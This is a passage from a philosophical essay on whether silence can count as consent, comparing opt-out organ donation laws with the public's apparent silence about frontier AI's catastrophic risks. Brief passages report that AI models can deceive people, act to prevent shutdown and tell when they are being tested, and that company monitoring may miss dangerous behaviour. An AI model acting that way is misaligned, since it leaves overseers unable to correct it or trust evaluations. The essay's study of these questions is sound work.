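In England and the Netherlands, staff talk to the family before taking organs, so relatives effectively decide how much weight a dead person's silence carries. Fewer than half agree to donation when the person had registered nothing in England or was recorded as "no objection" in the Netherlands. Dutch families generally support donation when their relative had registered a yes, even though the law gives that registration the same weight as "no objection".

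This is some evidence that silence is a poor guide to what people wanted, because relatives often know more about the person than any register could record. But it isn't conclusive, because relatives are grieving and have wishes of their own. The English evaluation found that many of them understood little about donation and thought the decision was theirs, when the law had meant them to support a decision the dead person had already made. Trust in the health service matters too. Jansen and colleagues found that English families agreed more often in years when the public thought well of it. The share of families agreeing fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, but according to the evaluation, deemed consent was unlikely to be the cause.

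Early results from Wales showed the consent rate rising from 45.8% to 61.0% between 2015 and 2017. But McLaughlin and Mays looked at the longer trend and concluded that consent rates had not yet increased in either Wales or England. In the Netherlands, the consent rate among families who were asked rose from 48% in 2020 to 56% in 2025, partly because doctors no longer needed to ask the families of many people who had registered a no.

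A fairer measure is the share of all potential donors, including those who had refused in life, for whom doctors obtained consent. Jansen and colleagues found that this share fell slightly in England, from 37% in 2017–2019 to about 36% in 2022–2025. In the Netherlands it rose from 33.8% to 35.8% between the same periods, a difference small enough to be chance. (Their table swaps the two Dutch periods, but the yearly totals show which is which.) The pandemic makes it hard to say what either law caused. Still, neither law produced anything like the jump one might expect from the Austrian and German figures.

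### Is it consent?

The Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh argues in *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs* (2011) that failing to register an objection can be genuine consent. The main conditions are that the person is fully informed about what their silence means, and that refusing places almost no burden on them. These are stricter versions of Simmons's awareness, ease and cost conditions. Den Hartogh doesn't think governments have generally met them, and in *Can consent be presumed?* he concludes that the opt-out systems then in use did not meet the requirement that the dead person had consented.

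He discusses two objections to his own proposal. The first is that no government can guarantee that every citizen knows what silence means. This is true, but it doesn't mean that nobody in an opt-out system consents. A transplant nurse who knows the law and decides not to opt out may have consented, even if her neighbor, who has never heard of the law, has not. But doctors can't tell the two apart from the register, and widespread awareness in the country doesn't make the neighbor's silence consent.

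Den Hartogh says in a later paper that deemed consent is not a legal fiction if the person knows about their registration and its legal meaning (quoted in Williams and Manson, 2022, *‘Take my kidneys but not my corneas’*). The third Dutch letter comes close to ensuring this knowledge, at least for people who open and understand it.

The second objection is that opt-out systems are slightly manipulative, because they exploit people's habit of putting decisions off. Supporters reply that opt-in systems suffer from the same habit, since many willing donors never get round to signing up. That is a good argument for choosing the default that matches what most people want, but a weaker one for calling the result consent. The more a government relies on inertia to add donors, the less it can say that their silence was a choice, because people who never get round to opting out are silent for a reason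 that has little to do with agreeing.

The British government also overstated what most people wanted. It justified the English law partly by saying that eight in ten people would want to donate. Boadu and colleagues found that about 80% supported donation in principle, but only 56% said they were willing to donate some or all of their own organs. Another 25% said they would consider it. They divided the public into four groups. The largest, at 46%, generally favored donation, but most people in it had neither registered a decision nor discussed one with their family. It is hard to say whether someone who would "consider" donating has agreed to it by doing nothing.

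Silence also can't express some preferences, such as a wish to donate some organs but not others. In the UK, 15% of people who had actively registered as donors excluded at least one organ or tissue, most often the corneas. People see this option when they register, but an opt-out system doesn't present it to those who stay silent. English law partly addresses this by requiring explicit consent for rare or new kinds of transplant.

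#### MacKay and Saunders

In *Opt-out and consent*, MacKay (2015) argues that opt-out policies don't secure people's actual consent and so don't respect their right to decide what happens to their organs. He accepts that consent can be implicit, but thinks the person has to understand what they are doing. He doesn't conclude that governments should abandon these policies, because other considerations, presumably including the lives transplants save, may outweigh the lack of consent.

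In *Understanding (and) consent*, Saunders (2016) replies by distinguishing the claim that valid consent requires understanding from the stronger claim that any consent at all requires it. He thinks MacKay holds the stronger claim, which Saunders rejects. He also doubts the weaker one, though he agrees that the public must be widely aware of the system. As with coerced consent, the distinction makes little practical difference, because a surgeon who has only invalid consent still lacks permission.

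Some critics, including MacKay, prefer mandated choice, in which everyone has to give an answer. According to Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default*, MacKay and his co-author Robinson object that a default influences people without giving them any reasons. In his 2023 article, Saunders argues that this preference rests on an unfair comparison, because critics imagine mandated choice with a big public education campaign and opt-out without one. People who are badly informed may tick a required box without understanding it, much as they accept website cookies, and silence can be informed if the public is well informed. On his view, poor public education is a fixable fault in how governments have introduced opt-out systems. A government could send everyone the same letter and form under either system, and the only difference would be that willing donors needn't return the form under opt-out.

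He also considers the reply that mandated choice would raise awareness more, because people who ignored the form would be fined. He answers that the government can't fairly punish anyone for neglecting the duty until the public knows about it, so it can't rely on the fines to inform people.

Saunders is right that an active choice can be just as ignorant as silence. But if a letter doesn't arrive under mandated choice, officials can see from the missing form that they have no answer, and they can try again. Under an opt-out system, they record the missing form as a yes, so failing to reach someone looks the same as getting consent. The government then has less reason to keep looking for the people it has missed.

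The Dutch scheme is almost the improved opt-out system that Saunders describes, and it informed people better than the English one. However, 15% of the population remained unaware of the law, and families still refused most of the donations that relied on silence as consent. Saunders's argument therefore succeeds as a defense of what an opt-out system could be, but MacKay's conclusion seems closer to the truth about how the English system has worked so far.

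### Informing people and recruiting donors

Governments adopted opt-out laws to get more organs, and measures that increase donation don't always make silence a meaningful sign of consent. In 2025, a working group set up after donor numbers fell in England advised against mentioning the law in public marketing unless legally required, because people found deemed consent confusing. That may well be sensible if the aim is to win families over, but people who never hear about the law can't consent to donation by staying silent.

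Jansen and colleagues similarly regret that the campaigns were neutral, and would like future ones to present donation as the social norm. Some people who plan to opt out already fear reproach, according to *‘It’s like being conscripted, one volunteer is better than 10 pressed men’*. Under Simmons's conditions, silence would probably still count as consent despite mild disapproval of opting out, but it would be a little harder to interpret. The bill for Northern Ireland, by contrast, proposed requiring the health department to tell the public every year what deemed consent means and how to opt out (*Deemed consent for organ donation in Northern Ireland*).

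A yearly duty makes sense because the effect of notice fades. In England, the share of people who said they had ever seen, read or heard any publicity about donation fell from 45% in June 2020 to 27% in October 2022, presumably because many had forgotten it. More people also become adults each year, and the Dutch contact them as they turn 18. Anyone who wants to rely on a whole country's silence would have to do something similar, starting with a direct question to each person in a language they can read.

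### How donation differs from a catastrophic risk

Organ donation is an easy case partly because a refusal exempts the person who makes it, which makes the effect condition easy to meet. A person who refuses a risk that falls on everyone at once, like the dam's, is still exposed to it, however good the letters and forms are.

Misreading someone's silence also does much less harm in organ donation than it would with a catastrophic risk. Supporters of opt-out laws argue that the laws can't significantly harm donors' interests, because the donors are dead (*Governance quality indicators for organ procurement policies*). This probably goes too far, since many people care deeply about what happens to their bodies, sometimes for religious reasons. But a Dutch woman who never opened her letters would lose, at worst, control over her organs after her death, and her family can still speak up for her.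 If officials wrongly took her silence as accepting a catastrophic risk, she and her family could lose their lives.

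## Does the public know enough about frontier AI risk to consent by silence?

Hardly anyone seems to argue outright that the public has accepted the risks of frontier AI by not objecting. Some people say that using a chatbot amounts to consent, but that argument is about what users do and doesn't cover anyone who has never used one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doesn't appeal to silence either. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI has to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes".

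Writers who deny that the public has consented are easier to find. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of building a powerful technology "without the permission or consent of the people". Torres imagines the head of a Toronto fertilizer company announcing a new compound that might spontaneously detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company, and presumably nobody would think North Americans had consented to the risk because they read the announcement and didn't object.

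Torres adds that the companies don't ask people because people would say no, and Lovely also thinks the public would vote against the project. They may be right, but the case against consent doesn't depend on it, because silence isn't permission if nobody asked, even from people who would have said yes.

The title of Jain's (2026) poll report, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, comes closer to equating silence with acceptance. In the survey of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought AI was likely to cause extinction and didn't name it as a top issue.

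These figures are poor evidence that voters don't care. By subtraction, about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and also named AI. So roughly 93% of those who thought extinction likely left AI off their list, as did roughly 95% of everyone else. We can therefore infer almost nothing from that omission about whether a voter expects AI to kill everyone, just as we could infer little from silence about the road when supporters and opponents were equally likely to stay quiet.

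To meet Simmons's awareness condition, and the general requirement that people consent knowingly, the silent public would have to know four things:

1. Companies are running a catastrophic risk.
2. The risk is roughly so bad and so likely.
3. The public's own agreement is in question.
4. Others will take silence as agreement.

### Hearing about AI and worrying about it

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 5% said they had heard, read or seen nothing about it, and 19% said only a little. But the question didn't mention danger, so someone could have heard a great deal about AI without hearing that it might kill them. Over two rounds of the survey, the pollsters also asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, including jobs, privacy and utility bills, none of which was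 a catastrophe.

Many people worry about catastrophe when a pollster brings it up. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said that AI was developing too fast, though people can think so for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

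All three polls came out soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had given much the same warning before but received far less attention. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, cites a chart dated the day after the resignation and based on about 2,300 responses, in which 64% thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. One journalist described the change as a year's worth of shifting attitudes in a week. Blue Rose Research, the firm behind the chart, is aligned with the Democratic Party, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

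Worry was lower a year earlier, or at least took a different form. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over that YouGov ran for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Anthropic reports that for all but three of the harms on its list, most people said they were not worried. They mentioned crime, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". The questions differ too much from the later ones to measure the change exactly, but the public's awareness in September 2026 can't show that its silence in 2025 was informed.

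An open question is a better test of whether people connect AI with extinction without being prompted. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts answers such as "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, later in 2026. The surveys are small, with 300 people recruited online, and the organization warns that the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself. Someone who worries about AI might also fill all three places with nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change. Still, 34% is less than half of the 73% who expressed concern to Quinnipiac's pollsters, so many people seem to worry only once somebody mentions the risk.

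When people call AI risky, they often don't mean that it could kill them. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. About 49% chose one of the top two of five ratings for AI's risk to society, but only 24% did so for its risk to themselves. An event that killed everyone would be as bad for each respondent as for society. So at least half of the people who rated AI as highly risky for society were either thinking of other harms, such as lost jobs or fake news, or had not applied the danger to themselves. The researchers also introduced AI with examples like self-driving cars and apps that recommend music, but the warnings are about other kinds of AI.

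Even so, most Americans probably know in general terms that companies are building something that could be very dangerous. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 75% of US adults expected somebody to develop AI that matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and half thought it would come with minimal safeguards.

All of these surveys are American, but Americans are only about 4% of the people whom a global catastrophe could kill. The *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review written with guidance from over 100 experts, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In the Annenberg survey, 47% of those who hadn't used AI in the past month had heard little or nothing about it, compared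 with 9% of heavy users. The billions of non-users in other countries are probably not much better informed than American ones.

### Do people understand how serious the risk is?

In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how much they felt they knew about AI. Only 14% said a great deal, and 19% said hardly anything. These figures had changed little since April 2025, when they were 12% and 17%.

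How much people feel they know about AI isn't a good guide to what they know. Between September 29 and October 5, 2025, Bryson Gillette tested the knowledge of 2,000 US adults by asking which of 16 things AI could already do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. About 24% of respondents got at least 12 right, 61% got between 8 and 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent people from shutting it down. Both abilities matter a great deal to whether humans could lose control of AI. Self-described experts and frequent AI users tended to have opinions like those of the low scorers.

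High scorers were more worried, and 79% of them thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. If learning more makes people more opposed, then some of the public's silence comes from people who would object if they were better informed, like the board members who would have spoken up if Jones had mentioned the gas. But the comparison doesn't prove that learning more makes people more opposed, because high scorers were also older and more often college-educated. Low scorers were also less enthusiastic about the benefits, with 68% saying that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers, so they may just have weaker opinions about the whole subject.

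Eom and colleagues found that about 42% of their respondents agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33% disagreed. Some of those who agreed may have meant only that a chatbot waits for instructions. But anyone who meant it literally can't have knowingly accepted the risk that AI escapes human control, because they don't believe that risk exists. They are like Dougherty's novice diver, who doesn't know that deep water is dangerous.

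People may also hear about a risk without absorbing the information. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least engaging theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. The paper's suggested explanations include that people are reluctant to think about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between stories about extinction and their own lives. If this is right, many people who have heard the warnings are quiet because they have avoided thinking about the danger or can't picture it, rather than because they accept it.

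### What do the experts think?

A member of the public who tried to find out how likely a catastrophe is would get very different answers. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". Torres quotes one company leader who puts the chance that everyone dies at 20%. Torres also quotes Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, who would say only that the chance is "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

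Franzen, a technology journalist, is much less worried. He argues that an AI capable of threatening humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other powerful AIs to help them fight back. The first argument isn't very convincing, because much of the experts' disagreement is about whether intelligence brings concern for humans. The second is stronger, provided the other AIs are on our side. Franzen does worry about people using AI to hurt each other, as most Americans do. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

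Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, rejects the question. He argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that its products could destroy humanity, and has encouraged a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. He says the counter-argument is about "the framing", not the numbers. He is dismayed that journalists repeated Coxon's and Hubinger's comments but did so little to examine where they came from.

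Part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. Extinction within ten years is a narrower event than extinction at any time, and both are much narrower than "catastrophe". Estimates also depend on whether the forecaster expects companies to carry on as they are or governments to step in. But experts also disagree about the risk itself. There are no past cases of AI wiping out a species, so they rely on arguments and indirect evidence, which they weigh differently. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and each would imply a different level of danger.

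These differences imply very different expected death tolls. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive means about 800 million deaths on average, while a 1 in 10,000 chance means about 800,000.

### Can people accept a risk that nobody can measure?

Expert disagreement doesn't automatically rule out informed consent. When researchers first give a new drug to humans, they don't know all its side effects, but they can tell volunteers what it did to animals, how small the first dose will be, and that it may cause harm nobody has foreseen. A volunteer who understands this and signs up has validly consented to a partly unknown risk. Miguel did much the same when he agreed to an injection after his doctor told him it might have undiscovered risks.

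A similar statement about frontier AI would be short. It could say that some of the people building these systems think there is more than a 10% chance the systems will kill everyone within a decade, that others think this is fantasy, and that no existing test can settle the matter. Most adults could understand that without technical knowledge.

People can be told that a risk is disputed, and an honest statement would include Ball's side. This would answer Ball if he objected that there is no agreed risk to disclose, and that publicizing Hubinger's figure would spread the industry's story instead of informing anyone. His position also doesn't support the claim that the public has consented. Even if the danger is imaginary and the companies need no permission, it doesn't follow that the public has given it.

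A harder problem is that, on Dougherty's account, people who take on a risk they don't understand must still know roughly how large it is. They can't learn that from a range that runs from almost nothing to 20%. Suppose engineers told the residents below the dam that its chance of breaking was between 1 in a million and 1 in 10. A resident who heard both figures and accepted the dam anyway would have accepted a risk of up to 1 in 10, but one who had heard only the lower figure would not have. So people can permit a risk of uncertain size, but only if they know how high the credible estimates go and are willing to go ahead even if the highest is right. A third of Americans name AI as a possible cause of extinction, which falls far short of showing that they meet those conditions.

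The drug trial also has protections that frontier AI lacks. Researchers start with a few volunteers to learn about the risk before exposing more people, whereas a catastrophe that reached everyone would leave nobody to benefit from the lesson. They also talk to each volunteer and can check that he understands the trial by asking him to explain it in his own words. Silence doesn't allow that check, and no researcher would treat a person's silence after a news report about a drug as consent to be injected with it.

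### What the public can't find out

Some of the information the public lacks is unknown to everyone, including AI companies. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. They report that models are increasingly able to tell when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody hid anything in these cases, and the companies could honestly say they didn't know whether their models posed this risk.

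A company could also withhold what it knows. For example, it might find that its monitoring misses some kinds of dangerous behavior in its models and leave this out of its public safety report.

Even someone who carefully read everything the company had published would then think too well of its safety. This resembles the version of Miguel's story in which the doctor hides a risk. The cases may differ, though, because the company may have good reasons to keep some details secret. A precise account of the gaps in its monitoring could help someone exploit them. If publishing that account would make everyone less safe, the company may have no duty to do so, and on Millum and Bromwich's view it might not wrong anyone by staying quiet.

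That defense justifies keeping the details secret but not the conclusion, since a company that wants people's permission could say that its monitoring has serious gaps without explaining how to get around it. On Simmons's view, innocent ignorance of crucial facts can undo consent even if the secrecy was justified.

Companies test models before releasing them, so their staff can learn about a new model's abilities before the public does. Someone who judges AI by the products she uses can't have accepted the danger of a model she knows nothing about. She can take the model into account once the company announces it, but her silence before then was still uninformed.

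### Does anyone know that their silence is an answer?

Pollsters have asked what people know about AI and what they want done about it, but apparently not whether people think anyone is seeking their permission. There is some indirect evidence from a Bryson Gillette poll that asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. The most common answers were international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations, with the companies in fourth place. People who think scientists and regulators should decide have little reason to think the decision depends on whether they themselves speak up.

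Nor have the companies given them a reason. When a company launches a model, it announces what the model can do and how much it costs. This is like Jones telling the board about Tuesday without asking for objections. Some governments have held consultations on AI, but a request for comments isn't necessarily a request for permission, and some people never hear of it.

It is even less likely that people know others will take their silence as agreement. Nobody has sent the public anything like the third Dutch letter, which told silent adults how the donor register now listed them. No one openly defends the claim that silence accepts the risk, and this is itself a serious problem for the claim, because people can use silence to agree only if they know beforehand that it will count as agreement. They can't know this if no one has announced the rule.

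Theories that allow unintentional consent face the same problem. Bolinger's still requires behavior that the community publicly understands as consent, and Edward's daydreaming board member missed a question that Jones had asked out loud. As far as most people could tell, no one asked the public any such question about AI.

Even the people who understand the danger best do not consent to it just by staying silent. An engineer at one of the leading companies may have read the internal test results and think there is a 10% chance that her work will kill everyone. She knows far more about the risk than almost anyone who answered these surveys. But her silence doesn't give her employer permission to risk her life unless she knew that it was asking for her permission and would treat silence as a yes. Telling everyone else what she knows would fix their ignorance of the danger, but their silence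 still wouldn't be consent unless they met the same conditions.

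## Has the public been invited to object to frontier AI risk, and by when?

Governments have asked for comments on AI several times, sometimes with a firm deadline and an address for replies. That is more than companies offer when they launch a model, and it roughly meets Simmons's period condition. Whether silence in response could count as consent to a catastrophic risk depends on what the officials asked.

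### Requests for comments

In February 2025 the US government asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) gave anyone 37 days, until March 15, to reply by email or post. This is a reasonable period, about as long as the court gives class members in the Anthropic copyright case. NITRD, the federal program that collected the replies, published 10,068 of them, about 3 for every 100,000 Americans.

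But officials asked which policies would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". They listed risks among the many topics people could write about, but never asked whether companies may run those risks at all. Suppose Jones asks the board what to serve for lunch on Tuesday. A member could respond by objecting to meeting on Tuesday, but one who stays silent because she has no views about lunch hasn't agreed to anything. Officials also didn't indicate how they would interpret silence. They wrote only that replying was voluntary and that they would consider the comments they received.

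Most people who did reply were concerned with copyright. *AI in every home*, an analysis from the IAPP, a privacy association, counts 755 replies from organizations and more than 9,000 from individuals, nearly all of whom raised the issue. The finished plan didn't mention copyright, and it left out the guardrails on high-risk uses of AI that many organizations had requested. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Request for Information for a new US AI Action Plan* (2025), had said the administration might not be very receptive to safety concerns, but suggested replying anyway because it took so little effort.

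The White House (2025) took the "huge volume" of comments as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI. It doesn't seem to have drawn any conclusion about the 99.997% of the population who didn't comment, and doing so would have been hard. A second request that spring, about federal AI research, was open for 30 days, and NITRD published 333 replies to it. The first request drew about 30 times as many, but that doesn't show that Americans were happier with the research plan.

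The European Union came closer to asking about catastrophe. In the summer of 2024, the European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave AI companies, other businesses, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics seven weeks to comment on a planned code of practice for general-purpose AI. COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) preserves the online form, which was in English only and addressed people with "relevant expertise and perspectives". The form listed loss of control and help with making biological weapons as possible risks, and let respondents say whether the list was complete.

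Respondents could also say how strongly they agreed that companies should determine "acceptable levels of risks" for their models. This may be the closest any official consultation has come to asking people whether they accept a particular risk, but the question was about whether companies should set a limit. The Commission was following ordinary practice, in which organizations consult people about a risk but don't normally seek their permission. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes an organization as beginning to manage a risk by planning which people to involve and how much risk to treat as acceptable.

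COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, wrote several comments on copyright but none in the part of the form about catastrophic risks. That doesn't show that it accepted the loss of human control over AI, since its expertise was in copyright and the Commission had told respondents they could skip questions. According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the consultation drew 427 submissions, about one for every million people in the EU, and later surveys on two drafts drew 354 and 336. Another EU consultation, in 2025, lasted a month and dealt with definitions, such as which models count as general-purpose.

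The United Nations reached a wider range of people. Its telecommunications agency, the ITU (2026), reports that the UN held about six months of consultations before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, and received more than 1,500 written submissions from organizations and individuals. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

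UN News presented the meeting as being about whether AI can benefit everyone without causing "catastrophic harm". But the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a letter of March 18 in which the diplomats in charge asked only for priorities and proposals for the meeting's themes and structure. Governments put building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Because these answers helped set the agenda, someone who didn't reply missed a chance to influence what delegates would discuss for two days, but said nothing about what companies may do.

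AI companies have also asked members of the public for their views. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and in 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in various countries which of its models' answers they preferred. Both companies recruited the participants and did not ask the rest of the public, whose silence therefore was not a response. Asking how a model should behave also assumes that the company will build it.

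### When does it become too late?

The deadlines in these consultations applied only to submitting comments. Nobody took the March 15, 2025 deadline to end Americans' right to object to frontier AI. To meet the cut-off condition, a defender of tacit consent would have to name a later event that ends the period for objecting and that ordinary people can recognize as ending it.

One possible deadline for objecting is the start of a training run, since a company can't easily undo training. Similarly, in the case of copyright owners who don't want companies to train models on their work, COMMUNIA thought companies shouldn't have to remove works from models they had already trained, because this wasn't technically possible. It therefore thought the public should know the date after which opting out would no longer count. But companies rarely tell the public when they will start training a model,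 so people can't treat this as a deadline.

A release is much easier to notice because the company announces it. But by then the company's staff may have used the model for weeks or months, and a model could escape human control during that time. If people have to object before the danger begins, the release is too late to serve as the deadline.

A deadline based on internal use would be better, but outsiders can't see that use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. So if the deadline were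 the day AI began to speed up a company's research by some set amount, the public couldn't see it coming, and the company might not know whether it had passed.

The last possible cut-off is an irreversible loss of control, after which objecting would be pointless. An objection made the day before would also achieve nothing, because governments and companies would need time to act on it. The real deadline would therefore fall some months or years earlier, and people might not be able to identify it even afterwards. Opt-out organ donation also has a final cut-off, the person's death, but a refusal registered the day before still takes full effect.

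### Consulting people about something that keeps changing

The speed of AI development makes it harder to set a fair period for objecting. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of leading models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figure measures usefulness to programmers and researchers more directly than it measures danger.

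If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. They would grow by about 26% during a consultation as long as the American one and by about 37% during one as long as the EU's, which is probably tolerable. But they would grow almost sevenfold in the ten months that governments had to consider the health amendments, and tenfold in the year that the Dutch spent writing to people about organ donation.

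A consultation short enough to keep up with the technology is probably too short to explain a mortal risk to a whole population. One long enough to do that would end after companies had replaced the systems people were asked about. When the Action Plan request closed in March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models were reaching up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Anyone who was content with AI when the request closed was therefore judging much less capable systems.

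Even people who study AI progress professionally misjudge its speed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra considered this much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A new model had come out only two and a half months after its predecessor, and the estimated time horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12. The new estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If Cotra couldn't tell in January how capable AI would be in March, the public can hardly know how long it has left to object.

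A defender could avoid a single deadline by treating each new model as a separate proposal with its own objection period. This is sensible in principle, since silence about one model isn't consent to a more dangerous one. But Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025. If each launched four models a year, everyone on Earth would face 48 deadlines a year, almost one a week. Bolinger's point about the burden of constantly avoiding an unwanted signal would then fully apply.

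### Who could reply?

To object, Jones's board members only had to speak. Replying to the American request was nearly as easy for someone who had heard about it, since a one-line email was enough and people without a computer could send a letter. Respondents had to give their name and agree that the government could publish what they wrote, which might have put off a few. But for most people who could write in English, the mechanics of replying satisfy Simmons's ease condition.

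The rest of the world is in a different position. About a quarter of all people don't use the internet. The EU has 24 official languages but offered its form in only one. The UN offers the website for its dialogue in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. That is much better, but it still leaves out people who read only Hindi, Portuguese or Swahili. A person who can't read the question is worse off than the member who can't do a back handspring, because the member at least knows what he would have to do.

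People without a vote have a further difficulty, because no official's job depends on listening to their objections. The Action Plan request was open to all interested parties, so a farmer in Kenya could presumably have replied. An American who gets no answer can take the matter to a member of Congress who wants to be re-elected, but the farmer has nobody to turn to in the country where the companies are, and neither do immigrants there who aren't citizens.

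Children make up about 30% of the world's population, and a young child's silence can't permit a serious risk, however well adults explain it. Parents can agree to some risks on a child's behalf, such as an operation the child needs, but they probably can't let a stranger endanger the child for the stranger's own purposes, let alone by staying silent. Opt-out donation systems avoid this problem by excluding children, but AI companies can't exclude them from a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

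Some of these obstacles are financial. At the Dutch cost per person, writing to the world's nearly 6 billion adults would cost about €20 billion, and delivering the letters would be much harder in places without reliable post. Still, AI developers have announced data center investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, so cost alone doesn't explain why nobody has tried. A better explanation may be that nobody has decided what to do if a large number of people say no.

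### Is free speech a standing invitation?

Someone who thinks the public has consented could reply that people in free countries can object to frontier AI without an official form, in their own language and at any length. The press has reported the warnings prominently, and when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one person's objection reached millions of people. On this view, free speech is a better invitation than a consultation because it has no deadline and officials don't choose the question. People also sometimes have to speak up without being asked, like the whip maker that had to pay for the eelskins it kept.

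This argument is right that objecting is easy and safe for many people, and a government that punished critics of AI would make silence much harder to interpret. But the whip maker could have settled the matter with a short note to the seller, while a member of the public who dislikes frontier AI has no comparable person to write to.

Free speech also sets no deadline for objections. That is good in a right, but it makes silence weak evidence of consent, because silence on a given day may only mean that people haven't made up their minds. Silence could still count as provisional permission that anyone can withdraw by speaking, as with organ donation in England. But this works only if withdrawal is effective when it comes. If companies permanently lose control of an AI system, objections from people who were still deciding will have no effect.

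Free speech also doesn't provide the known way of objecting that Simmons requires. It isn't clear whether a complaint to a friend, a post that a dozen people read, or a letter to a newspaper counts as an objection, and no one has the job of collecting these and passing them to the companies. A member who grumbles about Tuesdays in the canteen hasn't told Jones that he objects, so Jones can't treat a member's silence in the canteen as agreement.

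The argument would also justify too much. People are as free to complain about a polluted river as about AI. If that freedom turned silence into permission, a factory could poison the river and claim consent because nobody had complained. And billions of the people whom an AI catastrophe could kill live in countries where it is dangerous to criticize projects the government favors, so they lack even this general invitation to object.

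Anyone who does accept free speech as the procedure for objecting has to count the objections people have made through it, including petitions and lawsuits against the companies and many ordinary complaints. A defender can't treat silence as consent and then ignore the people who spoke up.

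## Who has objected to frontier AI risk, and what does objecting cost?

Many people have objected to frontier AI by signing petitions, marching, suing and resigning. Explicit dissent overrides implied consent, so a claim that silence amounts to permission can apply only to those who haven't objected, though they are still nearly everyone in the world.

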